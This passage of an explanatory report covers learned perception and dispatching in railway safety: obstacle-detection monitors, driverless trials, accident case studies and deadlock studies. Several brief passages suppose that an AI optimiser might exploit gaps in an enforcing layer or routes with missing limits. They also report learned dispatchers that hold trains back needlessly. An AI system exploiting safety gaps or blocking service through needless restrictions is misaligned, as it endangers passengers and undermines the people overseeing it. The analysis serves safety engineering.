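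Unfamiliar objects are harder to exclude because nobody can list them in advance. The German safe.trAIn project tested a monitor that stores typical image features of every known kind of object and flags whatever doesn't match. *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025) shows the monitor correctly flagging a shopping trolley and a signal box that the engineers had left out of the domain. But the monitor also relies on a learned model, so it adds another chance to notice a problem but its output can't be treated as a trusted fact.

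The same is true of extra sensors. The safe.trAIn design combines cameras and lidar, and runs learned detectors alongside one that uses no AI. This makes it less likely that they all miss the same obstacle, but fog can still impair both cameras and lidar. A train that brakes when any detector detects something also brakes for every detector's false alarms. The Dutch team left its lidar out of the moving tests partly because the sensor box was unreliable.

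### CLEARSY's independent check

A conventional program can sometimes check an answer that it could not have found itself. CLEARSY built a proof of concept on this principle for the International Union of Railways. The task, as Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, sets it out, is to calculate how far the track ahead of a train is free:

1. A U-Net, a neural network that sorts the pixels of an image into categories, finds the track in a picture from one camera and proposes a path.
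2. An independent controller takes a picture from a second camera and looks for the edges of a rail along each side of that path.
3. The controller tests whether the two lines could be rails 1,435 mm apart, the standard gauge. They have to stay parallel, even in a curve, and may not bend or climb more sharply than a railway can.
4. It calculates the distance to the end of the confirmed path. If it cannot confirm a free track, the answer is zero.

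The known gauge makes the distance calculation possible. In a simple camera model on straight, level track, the gap between the rails shrinks in proportion to distance:

gap in pixels = f × 1.435 / s

Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels and s is the distance in metres. If f is 1,000, the gap is about 14 pixels at 100 m and 7 pixels at 200 m. At 200 m, an error of one pixel changes the result to 176 m or 232 m. Henon acknowledges that the prototype measures distance poorly because its cameras have no zoom.

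The team trained the U-Net on only 650 images from a train simulator game, and it reached about 90% accuracy. Henon does not report how often the controller accepted a wrong path or rejected a good one, which would be a more useful test of the design.

The safety argument requires the calculated distance to always be shorter than the real free distance, whatever path the network proposes, so it does not rely on the 90%. Lecomte (2025), in *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs*, reports that CLEARSY's controller was developed with the B method and runs on a safety-grade computer, so a proof can cover the program. Henon states as a principle that only a free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart, and the safety argument also depends on this claim about the world.

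That claim is too strong. Suppose a person is standing midway between the rails, 50 m ahead of the camera, and treat the person as an upright block 0.5 m wide. The lines of sight that just pass the person's sides meet the rails at:

50 × 1.435 / 0.5 ≈ 143 m

Both rails are visible up to that point, so a controller that checks only the rails could confirm more than 140 m of free track even with a person standing 50 m ahead. A person crouching there might not hide any part of either rail.

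The test also doesn't cover the space beside the rails. A passenger train about 2.8 m wide overhangs each rail by nearly 0.7 m, so it can hit a person who isn't blocking the view of either rail. A neighbouring track also has the right gauge, and Henon mentions that multiple tracks need further treatment.

Checking the ground between the rails with a camera would bring back the original problem, because the program would have to tell a person from a shadow or a clump of weeds. Lidar offers better evidence, because a pulse that returns from the track bed has crossed empty space, and a conventional program can check that. In the Dutch tests, though, the lidar points became too sparse beyond 90 m to locate objects.

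CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) presents the approach as compatible with the highest safety standards. Lecomte is more cautious, describing ongoing work that does not address the full certification process. The best guide to where the method will work is Henon's own condition that checking an answer must be easier than finding it. An AI's claim to have located two rails meets this condition, but its claim that nobody is present does not.

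### Checking what a signal shows

A monitor that checks only what a model has recognised also cannot catch the signs or signals the model overlooks. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) describes such a monitor for shunting signs.

A map of signal locations makes it possible to enforce a stop when the AI misses a signal. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), a simulated train halted whenever the model found no signal where the map showed one. Without the map or the study's checker, the train was safe in 100% of runs, but only because false detections of stop signals halted it before it made any progress. With the map, between 63.0% and 82.8% of runs were safe, depending on how the researchers used the checker. The detection model was weak, so these figures are better evidence of what the extra layers failed to catch than of what a current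 model could achieve.

The researchers also tried exempting stop signals from the checker. This is sound because a checker that wrongly rejects a stop signal removes a restriction. An enforcing layer should require evidence before it accepts "clear", but not before it accepts "stop".

### The safe.trAIn safety argument

The safe.trAIn project's 1% target for missed obstacles is meant to make perception "overall as good as driver". Zeller explains the choice of a chance per encounter by the fact that regional trains rarely meet obstacles. Converting it to an hourly rate takes one more number:

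dangerous misses per hour = obstacles met per hour × chance of missing one

If a train meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours, the 1% target allows one miss in a million hours. At that rate, the EU design targets of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour would allow the detector to miss one obstacle in 1,000 and one in 100,000, respectively. By the 3/n rule, testers need about 300 representative encounters without a miss to support the 1% target and about 300,000 to support the 10⁻⁹ target.

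To justify its target, safe.trAIn used the driver as the reference system, which requires data on how well drivers perform. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) provides 711 measurements of drivers' reaction times and distances to obstacles, taken at different speeds and with obstacles of different sizes and contrasts. Still, a detector could meet the 1% target on average and miss most people who are lying down at dusk.

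The project's safety case combines a controlled development process, redundant detectors, expert review of why the models give their answers, tests on real and simulated data, and monitoring in service. To organise the evidence, the team listed 22 ways in which learned components can undermine safety, such as wrong labels in the training data. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) names four that the project could not show to be under control: the gap between synthetic and real images, rare situations, the model's uncertainty, and changes in the data over time. Rare situations are the most serious of these, because an obstacle detector exists to handle them. The paper offers a strategy for a safety case but reports no measured miss rate to compare with the 1%.

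The team dismissed one further item, a change in what counts as an obstacle, reasoning that people will not evolve during a train's lifetime. But the objects people leave on the track do change, as electric scooters show.

### Driverless trials in 2025 and 2026

The Dutch trial has the most detailed published results. The train completed 49 driverless runs, covering about 392 km in 9 hours and 45 minutes. Early on, integration problems forced the safety driver to intervene as the train approached obstacles. After engineers fixed these problems, the train stopped at least 15 m from every buffer stop and every train it was due to couple to, and the team reported no missed obstacles.

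Those obstacle tests took place at about 20 km/h in good weather. Even if they had covered all 9 hours and 45 minutes, a record with no misses would show with 95% statistical confidence only that the system misses fewer than about one obstacle every three hours. The evidence on people is thinner, coming from at least ten runs with an adult-sized mannequin in a reflective vest, which would be easier to see than a trespasser in dark clothing. Ten detections out of ten are compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%.

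The detector missed objects in still images. The team had trained it on 8,835 pictures from the trial and checked it on another 600. They attributed the misses to distant objects, crowds and groups of parked vehicles. Since both sets came from the same trial, the results are little evidence of how the detector would perform on other lines. Europe's Rail's *Release of the Open Data Set* (2026) reports a general shortage of open railway data on rare, safety-critical events, which the new data set is meant to reduce.

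In Czechia, AŽD Praha ran a train with staff on board but no driver on the line between Kopidlno and Dolní Bousov. Railway Supply's *AŽD Praha expands its driverless rail project* reports that the train covered more than 3,000 km between April and early October 2025 and reacted correctly to animals and to a road vehicle that had ignored a level crossing signal. These encounters are more realistic than tests with a mannequin in a yard, but the miss rate can't be calculated from a list of successes without the total number of obstacles.

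The German AutomatedTrain project demonstrated a Siemens train that prepared itself for service and ran from its depot to its starting station without a driver. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* describes a separate safety platform that monitors the movement and puts the train into a safe state after a malfunction, but gives no detection rates. The project limited itself to trips without passengers at up to 40 km/h. At that speed, the Dutch train would need 68 m to stop.

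None of these results comes close to demonstrating a rate as low as one dangerous miss in 10 million hours, let alone one in a billion hours. They do support slow movements without passengers, in tested conditions and with someone able to step in.

### Which limits are hard and which are statistical

A limit on a driverless train is hard if conventional equipment can check the condition it depends on without using the learned perception model. If only the model can detect that condition, the limit is no more reliable than the model.

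| Limit | What the check relies on | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Never exceed the speed that suits the proven sensing range | Measured speed and position | Hard |
| Never run off the approved route or outside the approved hours | Map, position and clock | Hard |
| Never extend the authority because the model sees a free track | Authority sent by the signalling system | Hard |
| Brake if the detector stops sending data | A timer | Hard |
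| Never restart after an obstacle without a remote operator's approval | The operator's command | Hard for the model, though the operator can err |
| Stop if no signal is visible where the map shows one | Map, position and the model's reading | Statistical, because the model may report a signal that it has not seen |
| Never pass a lineside signal at stop | The model's reading, unless the signal's state arrives by radio | Statistical |
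| Never run into a person on the track | The model's detection | Statistical |

The hard limits also reduce the harm when the AI misses something. A train at 20 km/h has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy it has at 80 km/h, and a remote operator or a person on the track has more time to react.

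## What happens when the enforcing layer itself fails?

Every hard limit on a driverless train depends on conventional equipment, such as a speed sensor, a timer or an interlocking, and that equipment can fail. None of the five failures described below involved a learned model, but they show which guarantees a conventional safety system could fail to provide if a model operated behind it.

### False train detection: Fort Totten, 2009

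On Washington's Metrorail, track circuits located the trains, and the control system sent each train speed commands to keep it a safe distance from the one ahead. On 22 June 2009, a train stopped near Fort Totten station on a track circuit that reported the section as empty. The system kept sending speed commands to the following train, which was running in automatic mode and struck the stationary one. According to the official US report, NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the impact destroyed about 84% of the survival space in the moving train's front car. BTW Media reports that nine people on the moving train died, including its operator.

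A track circuit is fail-safe only if nothing except a signal through the rails can make the section read as clear. At Fort Totten, a fault in the circuit's electronic modules produced a false signal that resembled the real one, so the section read as clear even though a train's axles had shorted the rails as they should.

The track circuit had been unreliable for five days before the crash. IEEE Spectrum's *US safety board determines DC Metro crash was failure of both track circuits and safety culture* quotes the investigators' finding that the trouble began on 17 June, after technicians replaced a component and increased the transmitter's power. Train operators did not report a problem. They would have noticed only reduced speed commands, which a working system also sends to keep trains apart.

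Metrorail's control system had failed to detect trains in a similar way in 2005, when two near-collisions occurred near Rosslyn station. BTW Media reports that a test developed afterwards could have exposed the Fort Totten defect, but Metrorail did not adopt it across the network. After the 2009 collision, Metrorail introduced a test procedure that can detect the false signal. The NTSB warned that an unsafe condition could still persist for some time unless technicians repeated the procedure periodically.

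Periodic testing alone would have been a weak defence here, because a monthly test on a fixed date had about a one in six chance of falling within those five days. A test immediately after the work on 17 June would have been much more likely to find the fault.

### Equipment that failed to a permissive state: Wenzhou, 2011

On 23 July 2011, a Chinese high-speed train ran into the back of another near Wenzhou, killing 40 people and injuring 172. The trackside control equipment should have shown a stop signal whenever a train occupied the section or the equipment failed. Five days later, the head of the Shanghai Railway Bureau told investigators that after a lightning strike the system had "failed to turn a green light to red", as Railway Gazette reported.

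According to doc.surf's encyclopedia article *Wenzhou train collision*, the official report traced the failure to an LKD2-T1 signal assembly. After the lightning strike, the assembly falsely indicated to the control centre that a section of track was unoccupied. Its designers had evidently not ensured that damage to it would always lead to a restriction.

The official report, as quoted by Han (2012), blamed "serious design flaws" in the train control system, along with inadequate safety procedures and a poor response to the failure. The railway ministry lowered the speed of high-speed trains and recalled the flawed equipment. It also modified the controls on three lines, according to China Daily's *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (2011).

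### Safety data lost in a restart: the Cambrian line, 2017

The Cambrian line in Wales has used in-cab signalling since 2011, as a British pilot of the European system. Some of its temporary speed restrictions were on the approaches to level crossings, to give people more time to get off the track. The system should have sent every restriction to every train and supervised compliance to SIL 4.

*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, 2019) reports that four trains ran without this data on the morning of 20 October 2017. One approached a crossing at 80 km/h instead of 30 km/h. Nobody was hurt. If someone at a crossing first sees a train when it is 300 m away, they have 36 seconds before it arrives at 30 km/h, but 13.5 seconds at 80 km/h.

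The signalling computer had restarted automatically the previous evening without uploading the restrictions, but a screen in the control centre still showed them as loaded, according to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*. The signallers relied on that screen to show what the trains were receiving, so they learned of the failure only when a driver reported that long-standing restrictions were missing from the cab display.

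Drivers also received the restrictions in weekly notices, and their memory of these was a useful but fragile safeguard. RAIB found that staff relied heavily on the speed shown by the system, which could override what they remembered.

One of RAIB's five recommendations concerned how a railway, as the client, checks its suppliers' safety work. It called for clear requirements on the evidence each supplier must provide, and for that evidence to be traceable throughout a project. Stewart (2024), writing for the regulator ORR, reported the closure of the last two recommendations in March 2024, more than six years after the incident.

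### A protection removed by an unforeseen sequence: Joo Koon, 2017

In communications-based train control, trains report their positions by radio, and the system surrounds each train with a protective zone that others may not enter. Engineers in Singapore call this zone a bubble. In November 2017, Singapore's East-West Line used such a system on a new extension and an older system on the rest of the line.

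On 15 November, a train with a signalling fault stopped at Joo Koon station to let passengers off, and the train behind ran into it. The first day's count was 29 people injured. The stationary train had lost its protective bubble, so the following train treated it as three cars long instead of six and miscalculated the distance, according to Stomp's *Joo Koon train collision*.

*LTA's explanation raises more questions than answers*, by Giam, summarises the Land Transport Authority's (LTA) findings on how the train lost its two bubbles. It lost one to an abnormal condition as it left the depot, and a trackside device unexpectedly disabled the other at Clementi, long before the collision. In *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, the minister said that the bubble disappeared only if the failures occurred in a specific order, which the supplier, Thales,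 had not anticipated.

Staff had learned in training that a train would always have at least one bubble, according to the enthusiast site Land Transport Guru. They therefore had little reason to suspect that a train reporting a signalling fault had no protection at all.

The LTA and the operator immediately separated the old and new systems, so passengers had to take a bus between two stations. Torque reported that Thales modified the incompatible trackside circuit and began changing the software so that bubbles could not disappear inadvertently. Thales also set up a simulation laboratory in Singapore for more tests.

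### A fault in a standby computer: Tsuen Wan, 2019

On 18 March 2019, Hong Kong's metro operator, MTR, was testing new signalling on the Tsuen Wan line overnight. The system had a main zone controller and standby controllers to take over from it. Whichever controller was active should have prevented two trains from entering the same crossover, where points connect neighbouring tracks.

After one of the standby controllers took over, two trains entered the crossover at Central station at the same time and collided, injuring a driver. According to Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD, 2019), a programming error introduced while the contractor was correcting the software had left the standby without the data for that crossover. This broke the assumption that the standby would enforce the same limits as the main computer.

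MTR blamed errors by Thales, which also supplied this system, while the government criticised MTR for relying too heavily on the contractor, as Tsang reported in the *South China Morning Post*. The government barred further tests with moving trains until MTR had finished the remedial work and EMSD had inspected the system and confirmed it was safe.

### How an AI could change the risk

An AI could encounter a rare flaw in the safety system sooner than people would, because it may use the system's permissions more often and more fully. Suppose the flaw appears only when one train follows another as closely as the rules allow, and then only once in a million times. If signallers send 50 trains a day that closely across a network, they will encounter it about once every 55 years on average. A traffic management system that sends 500 trains a day that closely will encounter it about once every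 five and a half years.

An optimiser may also favour routes where a limit is missing. If a 30 km/h limit on a damaged bridge disappears from the data, the route over the bridge appears faster, and the optimiser may send more trains that way, which a signaller who remembers the damage would not do.

This is inference, since none of the five cases involved an optimiser. The nearest evidence is Zhao's metro simulation, in which some learned drivers appeared to rely on the shield to brake, but the simulation does not show that models find gaps in an enforcing layer. An optimiser's heavy use of permissions could also help engineers test the interlocking before a system enters service. They could run the optimiser against a copy of the interlocking for millions of simulated hours and investigate every dangerous permission it receives. This would not reveal a fault that develops later in a real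 track circuit.

There is better evidence that people come to trust a safety system too much. RAIB found this on the Cambrian line, and staff in Singapore had been taught to expect protection. It is a further inference that AI would make people less likely to notice an odd permission. A signaller who supervises hundreds of automatic requests has less reason to remember each restriction, and a driverless train has no driver to notice that a restriction is missing.

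Software can also improve on human memory. A simple program that compared each morning's speed restrictions with the previous day's could have raised an alarm on the Cambrian line before the first train left. A learned model could look for less obvious changes, provided it could only add restrictions.

### Start-up checks

The safest way to restart an enforcing layer is in its most restrictive state, with signals at stop and sections marked as occupied until the equipment has established otherwise. Speed restrictions need a check that follows the data all the way to the train. For the damaged bridge near the example station, the check could work like this:

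1. The control centre sends the 30 km/h restriction to the computer that transmits data to trains.
2. That computer returns the full list of restrictions it now holds.
3. A separate program compares the list with the original orders. If an entry is missing, trains stay at a low speed throughout the area.
4. The first train returns the limit it has received for the bridge, and the program checks it again.

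The Cambrian screen failed because it did not provide this kind of confirmation. The check would not catch an error in the original order.

A switch to a standby computer needs the same treatment as a restart. Before trains move, engineers can make each standby take over, then request conflicting routes, such as A2 and B2 at the example station. If both signals clear, the standby is unsafe. An interlocking with 190 routes has 17,955 pairs, few enough for a simulator to try them all. Engineers also need to repeat the tests after every software correction, because a correction introduced the error at Tsuen Wan.

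### Independent confirmation of data

Comparing neighbouring detectors can reveal a train that one of them has missed. A train arriving on track 2 from the west should occupy the approach W, then J1 over the points, then T2. If J1 becomes clear but T2 never reads as occupied, a train has disappeared from the data. The control table offers some protection because route A2 releases only once the train is detected in T2, so the route stays locked and signal B cannot clear for track 2.

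A collision could still happen if staff misunderstood this protection. They would see a locked route and an apparently empty track, and might force the release. The interlocking should therefore report "train lost between J1 and T2", and treat T2 as occupied until someone has found the train.

A second source, such as a trackside axle counter, could also have exposed the error at Joo Koon. If every car has four axles, a six-car train has 24 and a three-car train has 12. A count of 24 would contradict a train length of three cars, and the system could then hold the following train back.

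### Monitoring refusals

Railways should record every request the enforcing layer refuses, along with the location and the reason for the refusal. A sudden increase in refusals may mean that a detector has failed or that the AI is planning from outdated data. A sudden decrease can be more dangerous, because the layer may have stopped enforcing a limit.

If an AI's requests produce an average of 20 independent refusals a day, the probability of a day with none is e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. Such a day would justify stopping the AI's requests and checking the enforcing layer. At a quiet station that averages one refusal a week, there is a 5% chance of three weeks passing without one. Monitoring refusals there would therefore be far too slow to detect a fault like the one at Fort Totten.

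Engineers can find out sooner whether the enforcing layer still works by deliberately sending it a request it has to refuse. They should do this only on an isolated copy of the system, or when no train can act on a permission granted by mistake. Testing a copy can reveal errors in the program or its data, but not a faulty track circuit.

The same record should include refusals by people. If a driver questions an order, other trains may have received the same mistaken order, so the control centre should stop those trains until it has checked the order.

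### Running with the layer out of use

An AI that may request routes because an interlocking checks them has no such justification when the interlocking is out of use. Its permission should end automatically:

G ( accept_request(AI) → healthy(interlocking) ∧ healthy(protection) )

The "healthy" value must come from a monitor outside the AI and must become false if the monitor stops receiving fresh data. When the equipment returns to service, a person should restore the AI's access only after the start-up checks. During the fault, the AI may still display train positions and suggest restrictions, but it should not recommend movements that nobody can independently check for safety.

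When the enforcing layer fails, people need rules they can follow under pressure. La Voz de Galicia's *La Guardia Civil investiga si detrás del «fallo humano» de Urda hubo presiones* (2026) reports that Spanish investigators found omitted safety checks, excessive workloads and poor instructions in three incidents in 2019 and 2020 that resembled running with failed protection. Unions also allege pressure to keep trains moving during such faults.

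The collision near Urda, in central Spain, on 28 October 2026 also followed a failure of train protection, but investigators have not yet established its cause. According to *AITAT details Urda accident in first report* (Bustos, 2026), protection failed at 08:31 and trains began running under lineside signals. At 08:53 a high-speed train hit another standing at a signal, and the provisional death toll was 69. The investigators reported that the barriers needed to prevent the collision had not operated, but drew no definitive conclusions. Their second report left every hypothesis open, according to elDiario.es' *Qué dice el segundo informe sobre el accidente ferroviario de Urda* (2026), and El Español reported that they were still investigating at the site on 2 December.

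The driver of another train is confirmed to have refused an incorrect instruction to proceed at normal speed (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026, *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track*). The driver insisted on running on sight, and the controller agreed. An automatic driver that simply carried out valid-looking orders would not have provided this check.

A low speed limit is a better default than relying on someone to object. After the accident, elDiario.es reported that the Spanish operator Renfe would instruct its drivers to restart at 40 km/h if this type of train protection failed. With a 5-second delay and braking at 0.7 m/s², a train needs about 144 m to stop from 40 km/h, compared with about 2.5 km from 200 km/h. The lower speed helps only if the driver can see far enough ahead, so the train may have to run even slower in fog or on a curve.

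Instructions can also fail to reach the driver. After trains exceeded temporary speed limits, the official safety digest *Overspeeds in blanket speed restrictions, south Wales, 27 January 2025* (2025) called for reliable ways to tell drivers about such limits, backed up by technology such as automatic radio broadcasts. Where possible, separate equipment on the train should enforce the low speed when protection fails, as ETCS does when a driver has authority to pass a stop signal. An AI driver should have no command that can raise or cancel that limit.

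## When is refusing or stopping the dangerous choice?

Running on sight, lowering a speed limit and holding a signal at stop reduce risk only if a slow or stationary train is safer than a faster one. This is nearly always true on open track for the first few minutes. It can be false in a burning tunnel, and it becomes less likely to be true the longer a full train stands still.

### When the detector reports smoke

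*Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, a French rail safety authority paper by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues, gives a simplified example of a learned model that classifies camera images of the track as showing no obstacle, a human, an animal, a tree, a rock or smoke. A human, animal, tree or rock triggers the emergency brake. For smoke, the train runs at the maximum permitted speed so that it does not stop in a fire.

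The example shows why judging such a detector requires knowing how the train responds to what it detects. If the detector misclassifies a tree as a rock, the train's response is the same, because it brakes for both. But if it misclassifies a person as smoke, the train accelerates towards the person, and if it misclassifies smoke as a rock, the train may stop in the fire.

Speeding up is a permissive action, and here it depends entirely on the model's reading of an image. Automatic train protection still caps the speed, but it cannot detect the person. Smoke can also hide someone, and the detector then reports only the smoke or only the person when both are present.

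The train's position can partly determine whether it should stop, without input from the model. In the open, the train can brake for smoke as it does for a rock. Inside a tunnel, it could keep moving at a moderate speed and alert a remote operator, unless radar, which smoke hardly affects, detects something solid ahead.

### Baku, 1995

On 28 October 1995, an electrical failure started a fire in the fourth of five cars of a metro train in Baku, Azerbaijan, and stopped the train in a tunnel, 200 m beyond Uldus station and 2,000 m short of Narimanov. The fire killed 289 people and injured 265, according to *Fire evacuation in underground transportation systems*, a review from Lund University (Fridolf, 2010).

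The driver telephoned the control centre and told the operators to cut the traction current. This restrictive action protects people who climb down onto the track, but it also disabled the emergency door openers, which needed electricity. Passengers had to slide the doors open by hand while others leaned against them. Some smashed the windows, which let the smoke in. Most of the victims died inside the train.

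The growing fire soon blocked the short route back to Uldus. At first the ventilation moved the smoke toward Uldus, away from the people walking to Narimanov, but after about 15 minutes the airflow changed and carried the smoke toward them. Even walking unhindered at 1 m/s, someone who had set out as soon as the train stopped would have covered only 900 m by then. A train at 40 km/h would have reached Narimanov in three minutes.

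Deseret News' *300 die in Azerbaijan subway fire* (1995) reported that a Moscow metro fire official said the driver probably should have continued slowly to the next station. But if the electrical failure stopped the train, as in Fridolf's account, the driver may have had no choice. Baku is therefore good evidence that a stationary train can be deadly, but not that someone made the wrong decision. People can also survive a fire on a train stopped in a tunnel, as everyone did in Zürich in 1991 after a passenger pulled the emergency brake.

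*Commission Regulation (EU) No 1303/2014* now makes the safe response depend on the train's position. A train with a defect that could affect its running must stop before it enters a tunnel. If the incident happens inside the tunnel, the train should continue out or to the next evacuation and rescue point, where passengers can get off and firefighters have water. For some passenger trains, these points may be up to 20 km apart, a distance that takes 15 minutes at 80 km/h. The rule therefore helps only if a burning train can keep running that long.

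### Lewisham, 2018

A long stop can be dangerous even without a fire. The same regulation warns that an unplanned stop of more than 10 minutes in a tunnel may lead to panic and uncontrolled evacuation. On the cold evening of 2 March 2018, passengers got off trains that had stopped in the open at Lewisham, in south-east London.

RAIB's *Self-detrainment of passengers onto lines that were still open to traffic* (2019), the official British report, describes how ice on the electric conductor rail left one train barely able to move out of the station. The train behind it reached the signal outside the platform at 17:37 and waited there, blocking a junction. That signal could not clear until the first train had left the overlap beyond the next signal. Within 18 minutes, ten trains were stationary.

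At 18:10 station staff told the signaller that the platform was clear, but the first train was still in the overlap. The waiting train was crowded and had no toilets. At 18:41, after 63 minutes, its driver reported that a passenger had opened a door and climbed down. Another train had passed that door two minutes earlier, and the conductor rail stayed live for about three more minutes. More than 30 people left the train. Nobody was seriously injured, but with people on the track, staff could not restore the power, and the trains' lighting and loudspeakers began to fail as their batteries ran down. Some trains stood for about four and a half hours.

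The signal correctly stayed at stop throughout, and the railway already had an exception for this situation. Since 2012, British rules had let a signaller authorise a passenger train to enter an occupied section to reach a platform if a supervisor approved and the platform had enough room. The supervisor in the signal box could have approved this alone, but staff took more than 62 minutes to decide on it. The supervisor was explaining the plan to the control centre when the driver's emergency call interrupted.

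RAIB found that staff expected the first train to clear the overlap soon, seldom used or practised the exception, and lacked confidence in it. RAIB's *Summary of Learning 4* (2020) notes more generally that expecting a train to move in a few moments can delay a decision until passengers start to leave.

### How correct refusals can lock up a line

Refusals can also trap trains when all the equipment works. Suppose four trains meet at the example station, and the stations on either side have room for them:

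```
                  track 1: train 1 -->
train 3 -->  A                            B  <-- train 4
                  track 2: <-- train 2
```

Train 1 cannot leave a station because train 4 occupies the single line to the east, and train 4 cannot enter because both station tracks are full. Trains 2 and 3 block each other in the same way to the west. The interlocking correctly refuses every request, and the trains will stand still until somebody reverses one. This is a deadlock, which *Standardized feature extraction from pairwise conflicts applied to the train rescheduling problem* (2022) defines as two or more trains that cannot move because each is blocked by at least one other.

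A rule against collisions cannot prevent this, because four stationary trains satisfy it perfectly. Preventing deadlock takes a different kind of rule:

G ( waiting(t) → F moves(t) )

G again means "in every state", and F means "at some later time". The formula requires every waiting train t to move eventually. The interlocking checks only whether the next movement is safe now.

A program can look further ahead before it grants a route. It checks whether any train could run all the way out of the area while the others stand still. If so, it removes that train from the calculation and repeats the check for the rest. If it can remove them all, the route cannot cause a deadlock.

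Suppose trains 1 and 2 are in the station, and train 3 requests the line from the west. Train 1 could leave to the east, train 3 could follow through track 1, and train 2 could then leave to the west, so the program grants the request. If train 4 then requests the line from the east, none of the four could get out, so the program holds train 4 at the previous station. For 80 trains, the check takes at most 3,240 tests of whether a train can get out. It sometimes refuses a route that would have been harmless if the trains had exchanged places in a more complicated way.

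### What studies of learned dispatching found

Researchers often study this problem in Flatland, a simplified, grid-based railway simulator that the Swiss railway SBB helped develop. Its trains cannot reverse, so two that meet head-on stay stuck for the rest of the run. *Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Watson and colleagues, 2021) reports that a single deadlock can lead to others. The winning program, a conventional planner, brought 98.6% of trains to their destinations. Three leading learned systems brought between 66.4% and 88.1%, though the one that reached 88.1% attempted fewer of the difficult networks than the best-ranked learned system.

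All the leading teams limited how many trains could be on the network at once. One learned system let a train depart only if its predicted chance of arriving exceeded a threshold, initially 92%. Another team admitted one train at a time to each cluster of junctions. Laurent and colleagues also warn that if the penalty for unwanted behaviour is too strict, a model may learn never to send out a train, which prevents deadlocks but provides no service. *Mitigating the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Adaptive Train Scheduling* (2024) teaches deadlock avoidance last, because the model must first master finding routes and coping with breakdowns and different speeds.

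*Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026) shows the same trade-off in a system where one trained model decides when trains depart and another routes them. In the hardest test, with 80 trains, no more than four on average ended in deadlock, but only about half of the trains arrived. The departure model held many back until too little time remained for them to arrive. Replacing it with a simple rule that did not hold trains back raised deadlocks in dense traffic to about the level of a program with no learned parts.

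The new system outperformed its rivals in dense traffic, but the test conditions partly explain this. All trains ran at the same speed, which put about 64 of the 80 on the network at once. Other teams had designed two of the rival programs for mixed speeds. Four stuck trains per run would still seriously disrupt a real railway. A learned dispatcher can reduce deadlocks, but a separate check is needed to rule them out.

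The winning planner from 2020 guaranteed that all trains would eventually arrive after a breakdown. It held trains back when needed to keep the planned order in which they passed each place. The team found this sometimes stopped trains unnecessarily, so it added a way to replan the affected trains.

### Do needless stops lead to more overrides?

Each false refusal that staff cannot clear in the normal way gives them a reason to use an override command. Signallers at Bad Aibling used the substitute signal about once a week. If one use in 10,000 caused a collision, a station with that rate of use would have a collision about every 190 years. If an AI's needless restrictions raised the rate to ten uses a week, there would be a collision about every 19 years, even if the signallers remained just as careful. They might become less careful, because people who have cleared hundreds of false alarms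 have reason to expect another.

The evidence for this last step is thin. The near miss at Bruchköbel shows that one fault can lead to a dangerous override within minutes, but it does not show that frequent faults make staff careless. At Lewisham the danger was the opposite, because staff hesitated over an exception they rarely used. A railway therefore needs to keep overrides rare in service and have staff practise them regularly in a simulator.

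### Choosing the safe response in advance

Designers can reduce these risks by giving each situation its own safe response and specifying what may trigger it.

| Situation | Safe response | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Defect found before a tunnel | Stop outside | Position and map |
| Fire on a train inside a tunnel | Continue out or to the next evacuation point, within the movement authority | Fire detector, position and map |
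| Person or rock on open track | Emergency brake | Obstacle detector |
| No room at the next station | Wait at the present station | Deadlock check |
| Full train held outside a platform | Consider letting it in on sight | Clock, train detection and a named person |

These responses can conflict when a burning train in a tunnel comes to a red signal because another train is standing ahead. One limit bars it from stopping in the tunnel, and another bars it from entering the occupied section. Designers should decide beforehand which limit takes priority, because there will be no time to debate it during the fire. A sensible order puts avoiding a collision first. The burning train runs up to the signal while the control centre moves the other train out of the way. If that train cannot move, a named person may authorise the burning one to approach it on sight.

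A fallback can also have several stages. BSI's standard *Railway applications. Passenger alarm system. System requirements for mainline rail* lets the driver keep the train moving to a safe location after an alarm. The train stops automatically if it is at a platform or the driver does not respond. Europe's Rail's *T64 Reducing Movement Permission by signaller action for an area* (2026) describes a similar choice for a whole area. When the signalling system cannot deal with an imminent danger automatically, the signaller marks out an emergency area. Some trains then receive an emergency stop, and others only a shorter movement authority. Designers could choose where that authority ends so that a train does not stop in a tunnel.

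None of these exceptions depends on the model's confidence. When a train may continue depends on positions, clocks, train detection and people, and the learned obstacle detector in the table can only add braking. A confidence threshold, such as the Flatland team's 92%, can still help with ordinary dispatching, because on a real railway the interlocking would check each departure and a wrong prediction would cause only delay. An AI can also propose an order of trains for the deadlock check to test, or warn staff that a train has been standing too long.

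At Lewisham, a warning after 10 minutes would have come at 17:47. The platform was not yet free, but a manager equipped to clear the ice was in a nearby office. Nobody called him until 18:15. The supervisor could have considered the exception by 18:10, half an hour before the first passenger climbed down. The warning should go to one person who knows the decision is theirs, and to a deputy if that person does not answer within a set time.

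A driverless train whose radio fails in a tunnel can't get instructions from a controller, but it can still follow a response chosen in advance and run to the next evacuation point, if its movement authority reaches that far. If a red signal is in the way, the train has to wait, and its passengers may be in danger from smoke or may climb down onto the track. In a rare case, a model that passed the signal on its own confidence might save them. But a radio failure can affect many trains at once and cut them off from information about each other. A model with permission to act alone would then use that permission on all those trains when it had the least information about the track ahead.

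## Do the rules forbid learned components in safety functions, and should they?

The European standard for railway software discourages learned models in safety functions but does not ban them. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), usually known as EN 50716, rates artificial intelligence and machine learning "NR", or not recommended, at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4.

### What "not recommended" obliges a developer to do

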